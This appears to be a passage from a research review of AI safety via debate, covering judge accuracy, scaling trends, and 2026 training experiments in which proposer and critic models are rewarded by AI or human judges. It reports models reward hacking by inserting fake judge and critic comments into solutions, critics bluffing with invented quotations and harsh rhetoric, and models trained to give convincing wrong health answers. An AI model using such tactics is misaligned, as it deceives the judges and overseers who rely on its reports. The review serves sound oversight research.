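Average judge accuracy can be high even if the liar is favoured on some questions. The 77% accuracy in Arnesen and colleagues' debates could mean that the honest side has a 77% chance of winning on every question, or that it always wins on 77% of them and always loses on the rest. In the second case, a debater that can recognise the questions on which the honest side loses has an incentive to lie on them.

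Distinguishing these cases requires running two debates per question. If the honest side has a 77% chance of winning on each question, the two verdicts will agree on about 65% of questions (0.77² + 0.23²), and both will be wrong on about 5%. If the outcome is fixed for each question, the verdicts will always agree, and both will be wrong on 23%. The debaters have to write new speeches each time, because having the judge reread the same transcript would only test the judge's consistency.

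Splitting the questions into easy and hard ones partly answers this. Arnesen and colleagues' judge was right more often on the easy questions, so the honest side's chances vary with difficulty. But the 65.7% accuracy on the hard questions is itself an average, and could include many questions where the false answer nearly always wins.

Some debates count as losses because of flaws in the dataset. Michael and colleagues reviewed the human debates that judges got wrong and found that in 13% of them, the question rested on a false assumption or the official answer was plainly wrong. Even a perfect debate would therefore score below 100%.

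There are also theoretical reasons to expect some questions to favour the liar. Kovařík and Carey call a question unfair if one side needs a more complex argument than the other. For example, suppose the question is whether 20 particular switches are all on, and they are. Each switch had an even chance of being on, and each debater can reveal one switch per round for ten rounds. The honest debater reveals ten of the 20, all on, while the liar reveals switches that have nothing to do with the question. The judge still can't see the other ten, so puts the chance that all 20 are on at about one in a thousand. The liar wins, and greater skill wouldn't help the honest side.

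Kovařík and Carey describe a related problem that is closer to ordinary argument. Some misleading claims sound plausible and take a long time to disprove, so a liar can stall until the judge runs out of patience and goes with a first impression.

### A toy model

A small model with invented numbers shows how average accuracy could rise while debate fails on some questions. Let s be the strength of both debaters, and let d be how much a question favours the honest side:

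chance that the honest side wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × d))

As the debaters get stronger, the honest side wins more often if d is positive and less often if d is negative. Suppose d is 0.5 on 80% of questions and −0.5 on the other 20%. For comparison, the last column of the table shows a second case, where d is 0.3 on every question and honesty is always the best choice.

| Strength s | Honest wins, favourable 80% | Honest wins, unfavourable 20% | Average accuracy | Average if d = 0.3 everywhere |
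|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 38% | 57% | 57% |
| 2 | 73% | 27% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 82% | 18% | 69% | 71% |
| 10 | 99% | 1% | 80% | 95% |

As s goes from 1 to 3, average accuracy rises from 57% to 69%, but the honest side's chance of winning on the unfavourable fifth of questions falls from 38% to 18%. The liar's advantage on those questions keeps growing with s, and the average can never pass 80%. A researcher who looked only at the average would miss this and conclude that debate was steadily improving.

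Over the same range, average accuracy in the two worlds never differs by more than two percentage points. That is about the standard error of an accuracy measured from 433 debates, the number of test questions Arnesen and colleagues used. The difference becomes obvious only with much stronger debaters.

Splitting the questions into easy and hard groups might not reveal the problem either. If a third of the hard group were unfavourable questions, accuracy in that group would still rise from 54% to 61%, so the model is compatible with the rise Arnesen and colleagues found in both of their groups. A rising average therefore can't rule out that real questions divide this way, though the model doesn't show that they do.

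### Refutation or quotation?

Even when the honest side does gain from strength, it may be because a stronger debater shows the judge more of the right passages, rather than because lies are hard to defend. Much of the judge's gain in the hidden-text setting comes from seeing those passages.

The debaters' behaviour fits this explanation. During training, Arnesen and colleagues' debaters nearly doubled the amount they quoted. Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters used more and longer quotations that software could verify, while weaker debaters were more likely to repeat or invent quotations. Debater strength and the supply of good evidence rose together, so either could have made the judge more accurate.

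A likelihood ratio measures how far a finding should shift belief between two explanations. It is the probability of the finding if one explanation is correct, divided by its probability if the other is. Suppose, for illustration, that an upward trend is 80% likely if debaters win by refuting lies and 70% likely if they win by supplying evidence. The ratio is 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.14. Someone who began with even odds would raise the probability of refutation only to 53%.

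Other findings distinguish better between the two explanations. Arnesen and colleagues' judge was just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side could answer the other, as after longer ones. If this result is 20% likely when refutation matters most and 80% likely when evidence does, the likelihood ratio is 0.25. Treating the two findings as independent gives a combined ratio of about 0.29, which lowers the probability of the refutation explanation to 22%.

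The trend is much more informative about judge exploitation. If stronger debaters had mainly learned to fool the judge, the chance of accuracy rising would be perhaps 10%. A rise is then 8 times as likely under refutation as under exploitation, which moves even odds between the two to 89% for refutation. It is 7 times as likely under the supply of evidence as under exploitation. So the trend is good reason to think that these debaters weren't winning mainly by deception, but it is weak evidence about why the honest side won.

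A supporter of debate could reply that it doesn't matter why accuracy rises. The story contains more support for the true answer, so a liar who has read it runs out of good quotations first, which gives honesty a real advantage. That is a fair reply for questions about stories, but it doesn't help when the judge can already see a mathematical argument and can't follow it. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 tests included tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, but the debaters differed too little in strength to show whether accuracy rises with strength on those tasks.

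Researchers could separate the explanations by giving weak and strong debaters the same limit on quoted words. Khan and colleagues limited the total length of each debate, but a debater could still use more of its words for quotations. Researchers could also show the judge only the quotations and test whether judge accuracy still rises with debater strength.

### How far can the trend be extended?

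The observed range of debater strength is narrow. Arnesen and colleagues' fully trained model won 82.5% of its debates against a version trained only to imitate speeches, a lead of about 270 Elo points. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points over that range. If the trend continued in a straight line, another 20 percentage points would require about 1,350 more Elo points. A debater that strong would lose to the current one about once in 2,400 debates. This extrapolation is not a forecast, but it gives a sense of how much lies outside the data.

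The same problem affects the study with prompted models. Khan and colleagues found that a debater's strength depended most on which language model it used, and that GPT-4-Turbo stopped improving once it could choose from more than 16 samples. Arnesen and colleagues note that the link between debater strength and judge accuracy in that study is unclear among the strongest, GPT-4-level debaters, which matter most for predicting what stronger debaters would do.

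In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested a wider set of models in games between an overseer and a system that tries to defeat it. In their version of debate, the judge is the overseer, and the debaters count as winning when the judge picks the wrong answer. The researchers gave each model one Elo rating for judging and another for debating. They then compared both ratings with the model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better reply.

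They expect a model's skill at any game to stay flat while the model is too weak to play, rise with general ability past some threshold, and level off when there is nothing left to learn. They tested this on a simple counting game in which two players take turns counting up by one to four numbers, and the first to reach 21 wins. Language models wrote programs to play it. The programs' ratings followed roughly this pattern and levelled off once the models had found the best strategy.

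On three of the four sets of questions, more capable models were better judges in debate but had about the same debater ratings as less capable models. On the fourth, both judge and debater ratings changed little with capability. Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that a good judge might stay effective against very persuasive debaters. If debater ratings stayed flat as models became more capable, a given judge would remain about equally accurate.

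That would support a modest reading of prediction 4, in which verdicts don't get worse, but it doesn't reproduce the rise the other studies found. If more capable debaters had made the judge more accurate, their rating against the judge would have fallen. The difference may be partly because general ability isn't the same as skill at winning debates. The measurements are also rough. Each set had only 20 questions, so the accuracy for a single pairing of judge and debaters has a standard error of around ten percentage points.

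Engels and colleagues then consider how to oversee a system much stronger than the overseer through nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. For a total gap of 400 Elo points in general ability, they estimate that debate succeeds 51.7% of the time with the best number of steps. Their estimates for the other three games are between 9% and 14%, but a debate judge who guesses already succeeds 50% of the time.

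This estimate extends the fitted lines a long way. The 400-point gap is wider than the whole range of models tested, which scored from 1,103 to 1,377 on Chatbot Arena. The calculation also assumes that neither line levels off, although the researchers theorize that such lines eventually do. Beyond the tested range, debaters might run out of useful things to tell the judge, or they might discover obfuscated arguments. Accuracy might also jump, as it would in the prime-counting debate once Bob hardly ever made a mistake.

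### Near-optimal play on handwritten digits

Researchers can avoid extrapolating from a trend by making the game small enough for a computer to play almost perfectly. Irving and colleagues did this in 2018 with MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Two players see a digit that is hidden from the judge. The honest player names the true digit and the liar names another. They take turns revealing one pixel at a time, up to a total of six, and the judge decides which named digit fits the pixels better.

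The judge was a small neural network that the researchers had trained to recognise digits from six randomly chosen pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time, and they didn't train it further. The players were untrained and chose their moves by tree search, which tries thousands of continuations and uses the judge to score how they would end. This approximates the best possible play against that judge.

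The scoring rules favored the liar. For each image, the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any lie succeeded. They averaged three runs of each game to reduce the effect of luck.

| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar must keep to one digit | Debate, liar may change digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
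| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

When the judge saw six pixels, debate raised accuracy by almost 30 points. Requiring the liar to commit to one digit accounts for about half of that gain, which supports the rule that a debater may not switch answers halfway. But the baseline is low because the judge alone saw random pixels. An honest helper with no opponent could also have chosen more informative pixels, but the experiment didn't test this.

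The remaining errors matter more for the theory, because in those cases honesty was not the winning strategy. The liar still won on about a ninth of the images. The search had already found nearly the best moves for both sides, so more skill would hardly have changed this.

The successful lies in debate were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, whereas the judge's mistakes with random pixels were fairly scattered. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this probably happened because players could reveal only pixels with ink. The best proof that a digit isn't an 8 is a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, and the honest player wasn't allowed to show one. This resembles the unfair questions that Kovařík and Carey describe, since the rules prevent the honest side from making its case.

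The result doesn't contradict the 2018 theorem, which lets the theorist choose a suitable judge for each problem. But it shows that with a fixed judge and fixed rules, average accuracy can improve greatly while lying remains the best strategy on some questions. The game is far simpler than a debate in words, so we can't infer anything about language models from the share of questions on which lying is best.

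### What would count as strong evidence?

A better test would repeat debates on the same questions, with the same judge and debaters of several strengths. About 20 debates per question would be enough to spot large differences. If the honest side has a 70% chance of winning each debate on a question, it will win most of the 20 about 95% of the time. For Arnesen and colleagues' 433 test questions, this would take 8,660 debates for each version of the debater. Their judge read 10,016 transcripts in each round of training, so this is feasible. Researchers would need to pick out the difficult questions using one batch of debates and measure accuracy on another, because otherwise questions that the honest side lost by bad luck would look difficult.

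The theory would gain strong support if, as debaters got stronger, the honest side's win rate rose towards 100% on nearly every question, including those where the judge initially favours the wrong answer. The support would be stronger still if this happened on problems with no source text to quote, and if the gain disappeared when the debaters couldn't reply to each other. A better supply of quotations or a hidden group of unfavourable questions would not easily produce that pattern.

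The result most damaging to the theory would be a group of questions with reliable answer keys on which the liar won more often as the debaters got stronger, even if average accuracy rose. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also recommend looking at the worst cases because, in practice, a single piece of vulnerable code that gets past the judge could let an AI system copy itself out of its developer's control.

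A supporter could blame such losses on an honest debater who debated badly, as many honest debaters did in Michael and colleagues' human debates. But in 38% of the debates that judges got wrong in that study, the judge missed a clear argument that the honest debater had made. Researchers could test whether the honest debater is the problem by giving it extra help on the questions it keeps losing, such as many more attempts at each speech. If it starts to win, its debating was the problem, and training might fix it. If it loses even with the best reply anyone can find, the judge or the rules are at fault, and stronger debaters won't fix that.

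A fall in average accuracy might be temporary, so it would be weaker evidence against the theory than it first appears. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training runs, the debaters' answers improved while the judge's verdicts got worse.

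## Does training make debaters choose true answers?

In 2026, researchers trained models to debate answers the models had proposed themselves, instead of assigning them a side. These experiments are the most direct tests so far of prediction 2, that debaters defend true answers when they are free to choose.

### One side proposes and the other attacks

In these experiments, Alice chooses her own answer to a problem and writes a solution, Bob criticises it, and a judge decides whether the answer is correct. If the judge accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones, Alice gets more reward for them, and training makes them more common. Experiments that assign each debater an answer to defend can't show this effect, because training changes only how well the model defends the answer it was given.

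This is closer to what Irving and colleagues intended, since they wanted debate to improve the answers debaters give at the start. Kenton and colleagues would likewise keep only Alice's first answer after training.

Bob has less freedom than in the 2018 game, where he may give the same answer as Alice. Here he can only criticise her answer, and he gains whenever the judge rejects it. He can win by pointing out a real mistake when Alice is wrong, but only by misleading the judge when she is right. As Alice improves, Bob therefore has to argue for a falsehood more often, reaching three questions out of four once she is right 75% of the time.

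### What happens without a critic

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, keeping half the problems for testing. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below this level but soon passed it, so for most of the run the judge was weaker than the model it supervised.

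As a baseline, the researchers trained Alice alone. Her answers improved for a while and then got worse, while the judge's approval kept rising. She had learned to insert comments into her solutions that were written as if by the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

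In one of the problems, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order from 1 to 9, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top when there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch. Alice reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still in the pile or not, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders, but she had assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 may already be typed or may come in any of k + 1 positions among them, and the correct total is 704. In her solution, Alice also imagined Bob finding no flaws and the judge finding it easy to follow, and the real judge accepted the solution.

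Adding more judges may not solve this problem. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics with a judge and no critic, in a setup that suppressed the models' reasoning. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%. A strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the false answers this training produced.

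Kenton and colleagues found that gains in the judge's approval carried over to new problems more easily than gains in mathematical skill. They suggest that the same trick works on the judge whatever the question, whereas each question needs its own mathematics. If so, a few exploitable problems in a large training set could worsen the answers to the rest.

### Measuring the judge

The researchers wanted a measure that would drop if the judge started to accept everything or reject everything. Plain accuracy doesn't do this reliably, so they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

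MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, TN the number of incorrect answers it rejects, FP the number of incorrect answers it accepts, and FN the number of correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

Suppose that 75 of 100 answers are correct. A judge who accepts 60 of these and 5 of the incorrect ones has an accuracy of 80% and an MCC of 0.54. A judge who accepts 74 correct answers and 23 incorrect ones is almost as accurate, at 76%, but has an MCC of only 0.17. The judge's MCC fell steadily when Alice trained alone, but stayed stable for much longer when she trained against Bob.

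### Two points at the peak

| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy of Alice's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alice alone, rewarded by the judge | 3 | 72.6% |
| Alice and Bob, rewarded by the judge | 4 | 74.7% |
| Alice alone, rewarded for matching the known answer | 1 | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues treat training on known answers as a rough ceiling and ask how much of the distance to it debate covers. With one more decimal place than in the table:

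(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45

Debate therefore recovered 45% of the gap. This share is uncertain because the ceiling comes from a single run. The share would be 37% if that run had peaked one point higher, and 57% if it had peaked one point lower. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but admit that this is overconfident because they counted several attempts at the same question as independent.

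Much of the improvement didn't need Bob. With Alice alone, accuracy rose from slightly below the judge's own 66.7% to 72.6%. Bob made more difference after the peak, when accuracy declined without him and held roughly steady with him. The researchers consider this stability more important than the two points he added at the peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks, and so can't stop training there.

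Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. But simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions to compare sped up reward hacking, and asking Alice for short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy.

### What the critic learned

Some of the debates went as they should under the theory. One problem asked for the smallest possible product of two sums of ratios, and Alice answered about 15.86. In fewer than 100 words, Bob objected that her calculation used a value for the first sum that no three positive numbers could produce. He was right, and the true minimum is about 15.97. The judge checked his point and rejected her answer. In another debate, Alice correctly solved a problem about logarithms, and Bob accused her of contradicting herself over a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

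Early in training, Bob often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did. One version of his instructions told him to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions, and another told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice. After training, he behaved the same way under both. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped and quibbled over the wording of problems.

These results depended on limiting Bob to between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem. According to Kenton and colleagues, Alice's accuracy then collapsed. They think Bob has an advantage because he can tailor his attack to a solution he has already seen, while Alice has to write a solution that will survive any attack. But the word limit may stop Bob from explaining a subtle error properly.

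### Better answers from a worse judge

A smaller experiment from the same year, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, had a different result. The open-weight model Qwen3-30B played both proposer and critic on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged. In the published runs, which used one random seed, the proposer's answers became more accurate. They ended up more accurate than those from consultancy but less accurate than those from training on known answers.

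At the same time, the judge rejected more and more correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, whether or not it had found a mistake. In a four-turn version, it called the solution correct in its first turn and condemned it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge's verdicts got much worse after the first 50 training steps, yet the proposer kept improving.

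This is possible because Alice's incentive to be right depends on a difference:

incentive = chance that the judge accepts a true answer − chance that the judge accepts a false one

For example, suppose that 80% of Alice's answers are true, and that the judge accepts 80% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. The judge is right 78% of the time, and Alice's chance of being accepted is 50 percentage points higher when her answer is true. Then Bob learns to browbeat the judge, which now accepts 40% of the true answers and 5% of the false ones. The judge is right only 51% of the time, but a true answer still raises Alice's chance by 35 points. As Arcadia Alignment puts it, the judge only has to be informative on average.

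The incentive to choose true answers disappears if Bob can get every answer rejected. This may be why accuracy collapsed in the preliminary Gemini runs, where Bob won almost every debate. The MATH runs may have stopped before reaching that point, or the judge may have continued to object slightly less to true answers than to false ones. Nobody has shown that a useful incentive lasts through a much longer run when the judge is being exploited.

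### Why the two experiments disagree

| Runs | Limit on the critic | Proposer's answers | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, standard judge | 50–150 words | Improved and stayed near their peak | Stable for much longer than without a critic |
| Gemini, preliminary | None | Collapsed | Sided with the critic almost every time |
| Gemini, weakened judge | Word limit | Better than without a critic | Easily swayed by the critic's bluffs |
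| MATH, Llama judge | 768 tokens | Improved | Rejected more and more correct answers |

Kenton and colleagues think that the MATH problems were too easy. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of them before training, so it had little left to learn as a proposer or as a critic. Easy problems would also push a critic towards bluffing. If the proposer is right 90% of the time, the critic can earn reward by finding a real mistake in only one solution in ten. In the Gemini runs, by contrast, between a quarter and a third of solutions were wrong for most of training.

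The MATH experiment also limited each passage of hidden reasoning to 768 tokens, roughly two pages of text. Kenton and colleagues believe its designers did this to weaken a model that was otherwise too good at the task. The limit may also have made honest criticism harder, since finding a mistake takes more thought than claiming there is one. In Kenton and colleagues' own experiment, Bob could reason privately at length and was brief only in what he showed the judge.

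The disagreement is smaller than it first appears because of the word limit. Without that limit, the Gemini critic also exploited the judge, and more destructively. The critic in the MATH runs could write several hundred words, which leaves much more room for harsh rhetoric than 50 to 150 words.

The clearest evidence is about the judge's strength, because the Gemini team changed it while keeping the same debating model and problems. When they restricted the judge's reasoning, Bob mostly bluffed. He invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely said she had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. Llama 3.1 8B was also a weak judge, which probably explains some of the difference between the two experiments. No experiment has varied problem difficulty or the length of reasoning on its own.

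Letting Alice reply helped the weakened judge. Its MCC was most stable with a rebuttal, less stable with only a critique, and least stable when Alice argued alone. The accuracy of her answers followed the same order, and with a rebuttal it was almost as high as in ordinary debate with the standard judge. This supports prediction 3, that rebuttal helps the judge, though the rebuttals were poor. Alice responded to Bob's use of capital letters by using them too, and accused him of dishonesty. Even so, the judge somehow paid closer attention to the mathematics.

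### Does the critic have to be trained?

Training Bob is expensive, and it would be simpler to prompt an existing model to criticise Alice. Elasky and colleagues found that untrained critics help only when they classify answers better than the judge does alone. Arcadia Alignment imitated training by selecting among 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and found that optimising the critic added almost nothing.

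With no critic, favouring the solutions the judge liked best made answers to programming problems less accurate. Adding an ordinary prompted critic reversed this effect. On programming problems and visual puzzles, debate helped more than giving the proposer the same amount of extra text to think in, so additional computation doesn't fully explain the benefit. On formal proofs, the extra thinking helped more than debate. A follow-up analysis found that extra critiques helped mainly because averaging over them gave a steadier score, while picking out the most damaging critique added little.

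Preliminary runs led Kenton and colleagues to the opposite conclusion. Using a critic they hadn't trained worked no better than using none, and sometimes worse, so they call training Bob alongside Alice essential. Both findings could be right. Over a long training run, Alice can learn which mistakes a fixed critic never catches and use them on every problem. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that selecting among 50 solutions to one problem can't produce a habit that carries over to the next. Arcadia's critics also had no private reasoning, and tended to raise and withdraw several supposed flaws before reaching a real one.

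One of the published examples shows how an objection can succeed without being true. The problem concerns a network with a central point and N arms, each M steps long. A piece starts at the centre and moves at random, and the program has to calculate how many moves it takes, on average, to visit every point. The proposer had guessed a formula that fitted the one sample answer:

N × M × (N × M + N − 1)

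For two arms of length one, this gives 6. A weak critique also gave 6, and the judge put the solution's chance of being correct at 59%. The judge's estimate fell to zero with a stronger critique, which gave the true answer as 4.

The formula is wrong, and so is the critic's figure. The correct answer is 5. The piece takes one move to reach the end of an arm and one to return to the centre. From there it needs three moves on average to reach the other end, because half of its attempts go back down the arm it has already visited. The judge reached the right verdict because of a false statement, and a proposer trained on that verdict would have learned to avoid a bad formula.

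### Models that start out giving false answers

Most of these models already tended to answer correctly before training, so it is hard to tell whether debate creates honesty or only preserves it. Kenton and colleagues therefore instructed Alice to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. At first she complied, though she sometimes mentioned the instruction in her solution. During training she learned to ignore it, and her answers reached about the same peak accuracy as they did without the instruction.

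The same thing happened when Alice trained with no critic, so the judge's rewards were enough to overcome the instruction. Bob again helped by keeping the judge reliable afterwards. With the weakened judge, the team also told Bob to always argue for the wrong verdict. He fabricated errors throughout training and the judge's verdicts got worse, but Alice's answers became about as accurate as they did with an ordinary Bob.

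An instruction is easy to unlearn, as the researchers acknowledge. Brown, Kirch and colleagues tried something more persistent by first training Qwen3-30B to give convincing wrong answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of college subjects. They then trained it to win debates, with instructions to keep answering health questions wrongly and to answer everything else normally. In their version, both debaters state an answer and may agree or change their answers, which makes it the closest of these experiments to the 2018 game.

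On other subjects, accuracy climbed back towards its original level. This fits prediction 2, but it is weak evidence for debate itself, because the model could have answered many of the questions correctly all along, some runs used a judge that had the answer key, and adding rounds of debate slowed the recovery.

Recovery was much slower on the health questions. Brown and colleagues at first suspected collusion, but found that the debaters agreed less often on health than on other subjects. Recovery seems to have been slow because what the debaters learned on other subjects stopped carrying over to health, which made up only about 14% of the training questions. When the researchers raised this share to half, health answers recovered as fast as the rest. This is a milder form of the problem Lechner and colleagues describe, because truth was the better strategy on every subject, but the debaters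 were still slow to learn it on health.

### Did training settle down?

Self-play can cycle through the same debating styles if each debater loses the ability to answer styles it no longer faces. If both debaters change at the same speed, the win rate stays flat and doesn't reveal the cycle.

Kenton and colleagues had versions of Alice debate versions of Bob saved 5% of the training run earlier or later. Later versions of Bob did better against the same Alice for roughly the first 25% of training, and later versions of Alice did better against the same Bob for roughly the first 40%. After that, neither improved consistently, and the researchers saw no clear cycles. Alice's accuracy levelled off at about the same time.

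This is encouraging for the second half of prediction 5, that training stays at the honest equilibrium once it gets there. But the test would miss a cycle that took much longer than 5% of the run, and the players may have stopped improving because learning stalled. If they did reach an equilibrium, it was one where Bob almost never admitted that Alice was right.

The team separately tested whether Bob could do better by fixing Alice's solutions and training him with the answer key. When they rewarded him for classifying her answers correctly, he learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded him for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly, which suggests that a critic who can recognise the truth may still find it hard to persuade a judge of it. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or too hard to change.

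### True answers and honest arguments

In these experiments, the proposer's answers became more accurate while the critic's statements often became less honest. The 2018 theorem guarantees only that optimal play gives the right answer, and places no condition on what a losing debater says. In the prime-counting debate, if Alice correctly says that there are six primes, Bob can only dispute a true count, so he makes a false claim and loses. Because he would lose whatever he said, he gains nothing from honesty and can lie in equilibrium.

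Irving and colleagues also hoped for a stronger result, that both debaters would try to tell the truth at every equilibrium of a game in which Bob can give the same answer as Alice. The critic in these experiments is rewarded only for rejections and has no such option, so the experiments can't refute that hope, but they do show how easily a change in the rules removes the reason for it. Kenton and colleagues tried a version that allowed draws, which might have given Bob a reason to concede, but in preliminary runs it did no better than training without a critic.

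Kenton and colleagues compare Bob, the critic, to a highly motivated defence attorney and write that "Bob may lie" while the protocol works correctly, because only Alice's first answer matters. This is a reasonable reading of the theorem, but the theorem also requires Bob to lose whenever Alice is right, and trained critics have repeatedly won such debates. These wins count against prediction 1, that the honest side is favoured on each question. Carro and colleagues review both sets of results and call preventing judge exploitation an open challenge.

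What Bob says also matters because Alice and Bob are the same model, so the model a developer releases for Alice's answers has also been rewarded for Bob's bluffs. Kenton and colleagues want debate mainly because they worry that a model rewarded for one kind of cheating may become willing to cheat in general. The same worry applies to Bob's part of the training. They leave the effect of debate training on deception to future work, and propose reducing the exploitation in later turns.

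### Is a correct answer an honest one?

A false answer is dishonest only if the model knows it is false. Alice's rise in accuracy from 66% to 75% may mean that she became more truthful, or just better at mathematics. Training on known answers produced the highest accuracy, but it isn't a method for teaching honesty. The results show that debate supplies a better training signal than the judge alone, as the theory requires, but they don't measure how often Alice stated something she had reason to believe was false.

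A correct final answer can also follow from bad reasoning. In the Gemini experiment, the judge might therefore have had to solve the problem to tell whether Alice's answer was right, even after Bob exposed a real flaw in her reasoning. Kenton and colleagues note that this removes part of debate's theoretical advantage.

Mathematics problems have undisputed answers, so an exploited judge is much easier to detect than it would be on questions of judgement or taste. The runs in which Alice started with instructions to deceive come closer to measuring honesty, because in those runs she could often solve the problem and had to choose what to say.

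A better measure would use only questions that the model answers correctly when it has nothing to gain by lying. Brown and colleagues did this in a separate experiment with a critic that had to say whether it agreed with another model's answers. They first trained the critic to accept false claims about health, after which it caught only 8% of them, and then rewarded it for correct verdicts. When the judge penalised the critic for every false claim it accepted, the critic was catching about 74% by the end and was still improving. A critic without the earlier training reached about 90% much earlier. The gap between the two critics was wider with less reliable judges, even though the correct verdict was always the best strategy.

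## Which assumptions of the theorems fail in practice?

The theorems assume that the judge decides the last, simple step correctly, so they don't cover the unreliable judges in Brown and colleagues' experiments. The 2018 theorem also assumes that the honest debater can find the flaw in any false argument. No theorem shows that ordinary training produces the play it describes, so that has to be assumed too. Researchers have tested all three assumptions, some much more thoroughly than others.

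### Rhetoric and the human judge

A judge's random errors do debate little harm, because the true answer still earns more reward over many debates. Systematic errors are worse, because a debater can learn to cause them. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues looked for such errors in people in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026).

The experiment used four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers had most often thought guilty. Each side gave an opening that laid out facts, then an argument, then a rebuttal. The judges hadn't read the story.

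The team then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. Some of the new speeches were longer, some used legal or technical jargon, and some contained logical fallacies. Others relied on anchoring, the tendency to stick with what one hears first. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for naming the culprit.

The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). All four techniques had estimated effects in that direction, between 7.1 and 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. Style can evidently influence judges, though we can't tell from this which kind of style does.

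Debate relies on the opponent to point out tricks, but here the opponent had no chance to answer the manipulation. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches and kept the other side's word for word, so its rebuttal answered the original version. A warning might have helped, since the 88 judges who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. But judges were asked to identify that side after giving their verdict, so some may have named the side they had already rejected.

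The size of the effect also depends on how the debates were filtered. Liu and colleagues showed each rewritten debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one shifted towards the manipulated side and none shifted away, so typical rhetoric of this sort might move people less. Training would apply a similar filter, though, and far more persistently, because it reinforces whatever wins. The researchers told the models in this study to use the techniques, but the critics in the 2026 training runs learned to bluff without being told to.

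A bias damages the theory mainly when it helps a liar more than an honest debater. Suppose the honest side wins 60% of plain debates and either side can gain 8.6 points by using jargon. If only the liar uses it, the honest side's share falls to 51.4%. If both do, the effects roughly cancel, and training produces two jargon-filled debaters and about as many correct verdicts as before. The 8.6-point figure averages over manipulations of both sides, so it doesn't show whether jargon helps liars more.

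The judges' overall accuracy is more troubling. They were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. If the two groups were about the same size, that is 52% overall, hardly better than a coin toss. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking order, but each of the four stories used only one order. The innocent suspects in the two stories where the accuser spoke second may just have looked more suspicious. Of the 242 judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, against 46% for the rest, so a checklist to direct judges' attention may help.

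### Do people correct themselves more than models do?

Carro and colleagues chose ten little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules), and wrote ten specific questions on each. About half the judges began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. They picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

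People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028). After a consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. The people who read debates happened to start ten points lower, which makes the contrast less clear. They finished about nine points ahead, but with 507 people spread over five conditions, such a difference has a standard error of about seven points. In two other conditions, people read a debate before discussing it, and their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% and from 50% to 54%. Neither rise was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy rose in all three of these debate conditions, but the size of the gains is uncertain.

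The results for AI judges were mixed. In some runs, the researchers told the model to hold a true view of the topic in half the cases and a false one in the other half.

| Judge | Starting belief | Accuracy before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Their own | 41.3% | 57.6% (significant) |
| GPT-5.2 | Its own | 84.9% | 90.4% (significant) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Its own | 85.3% | 78.9% |
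| Gemma-3-4B | Its own | 72.3% | 47.5% (significant) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Planted | 50.3% | 60.1% (significant) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Planted | 52.3% | 50.8% |

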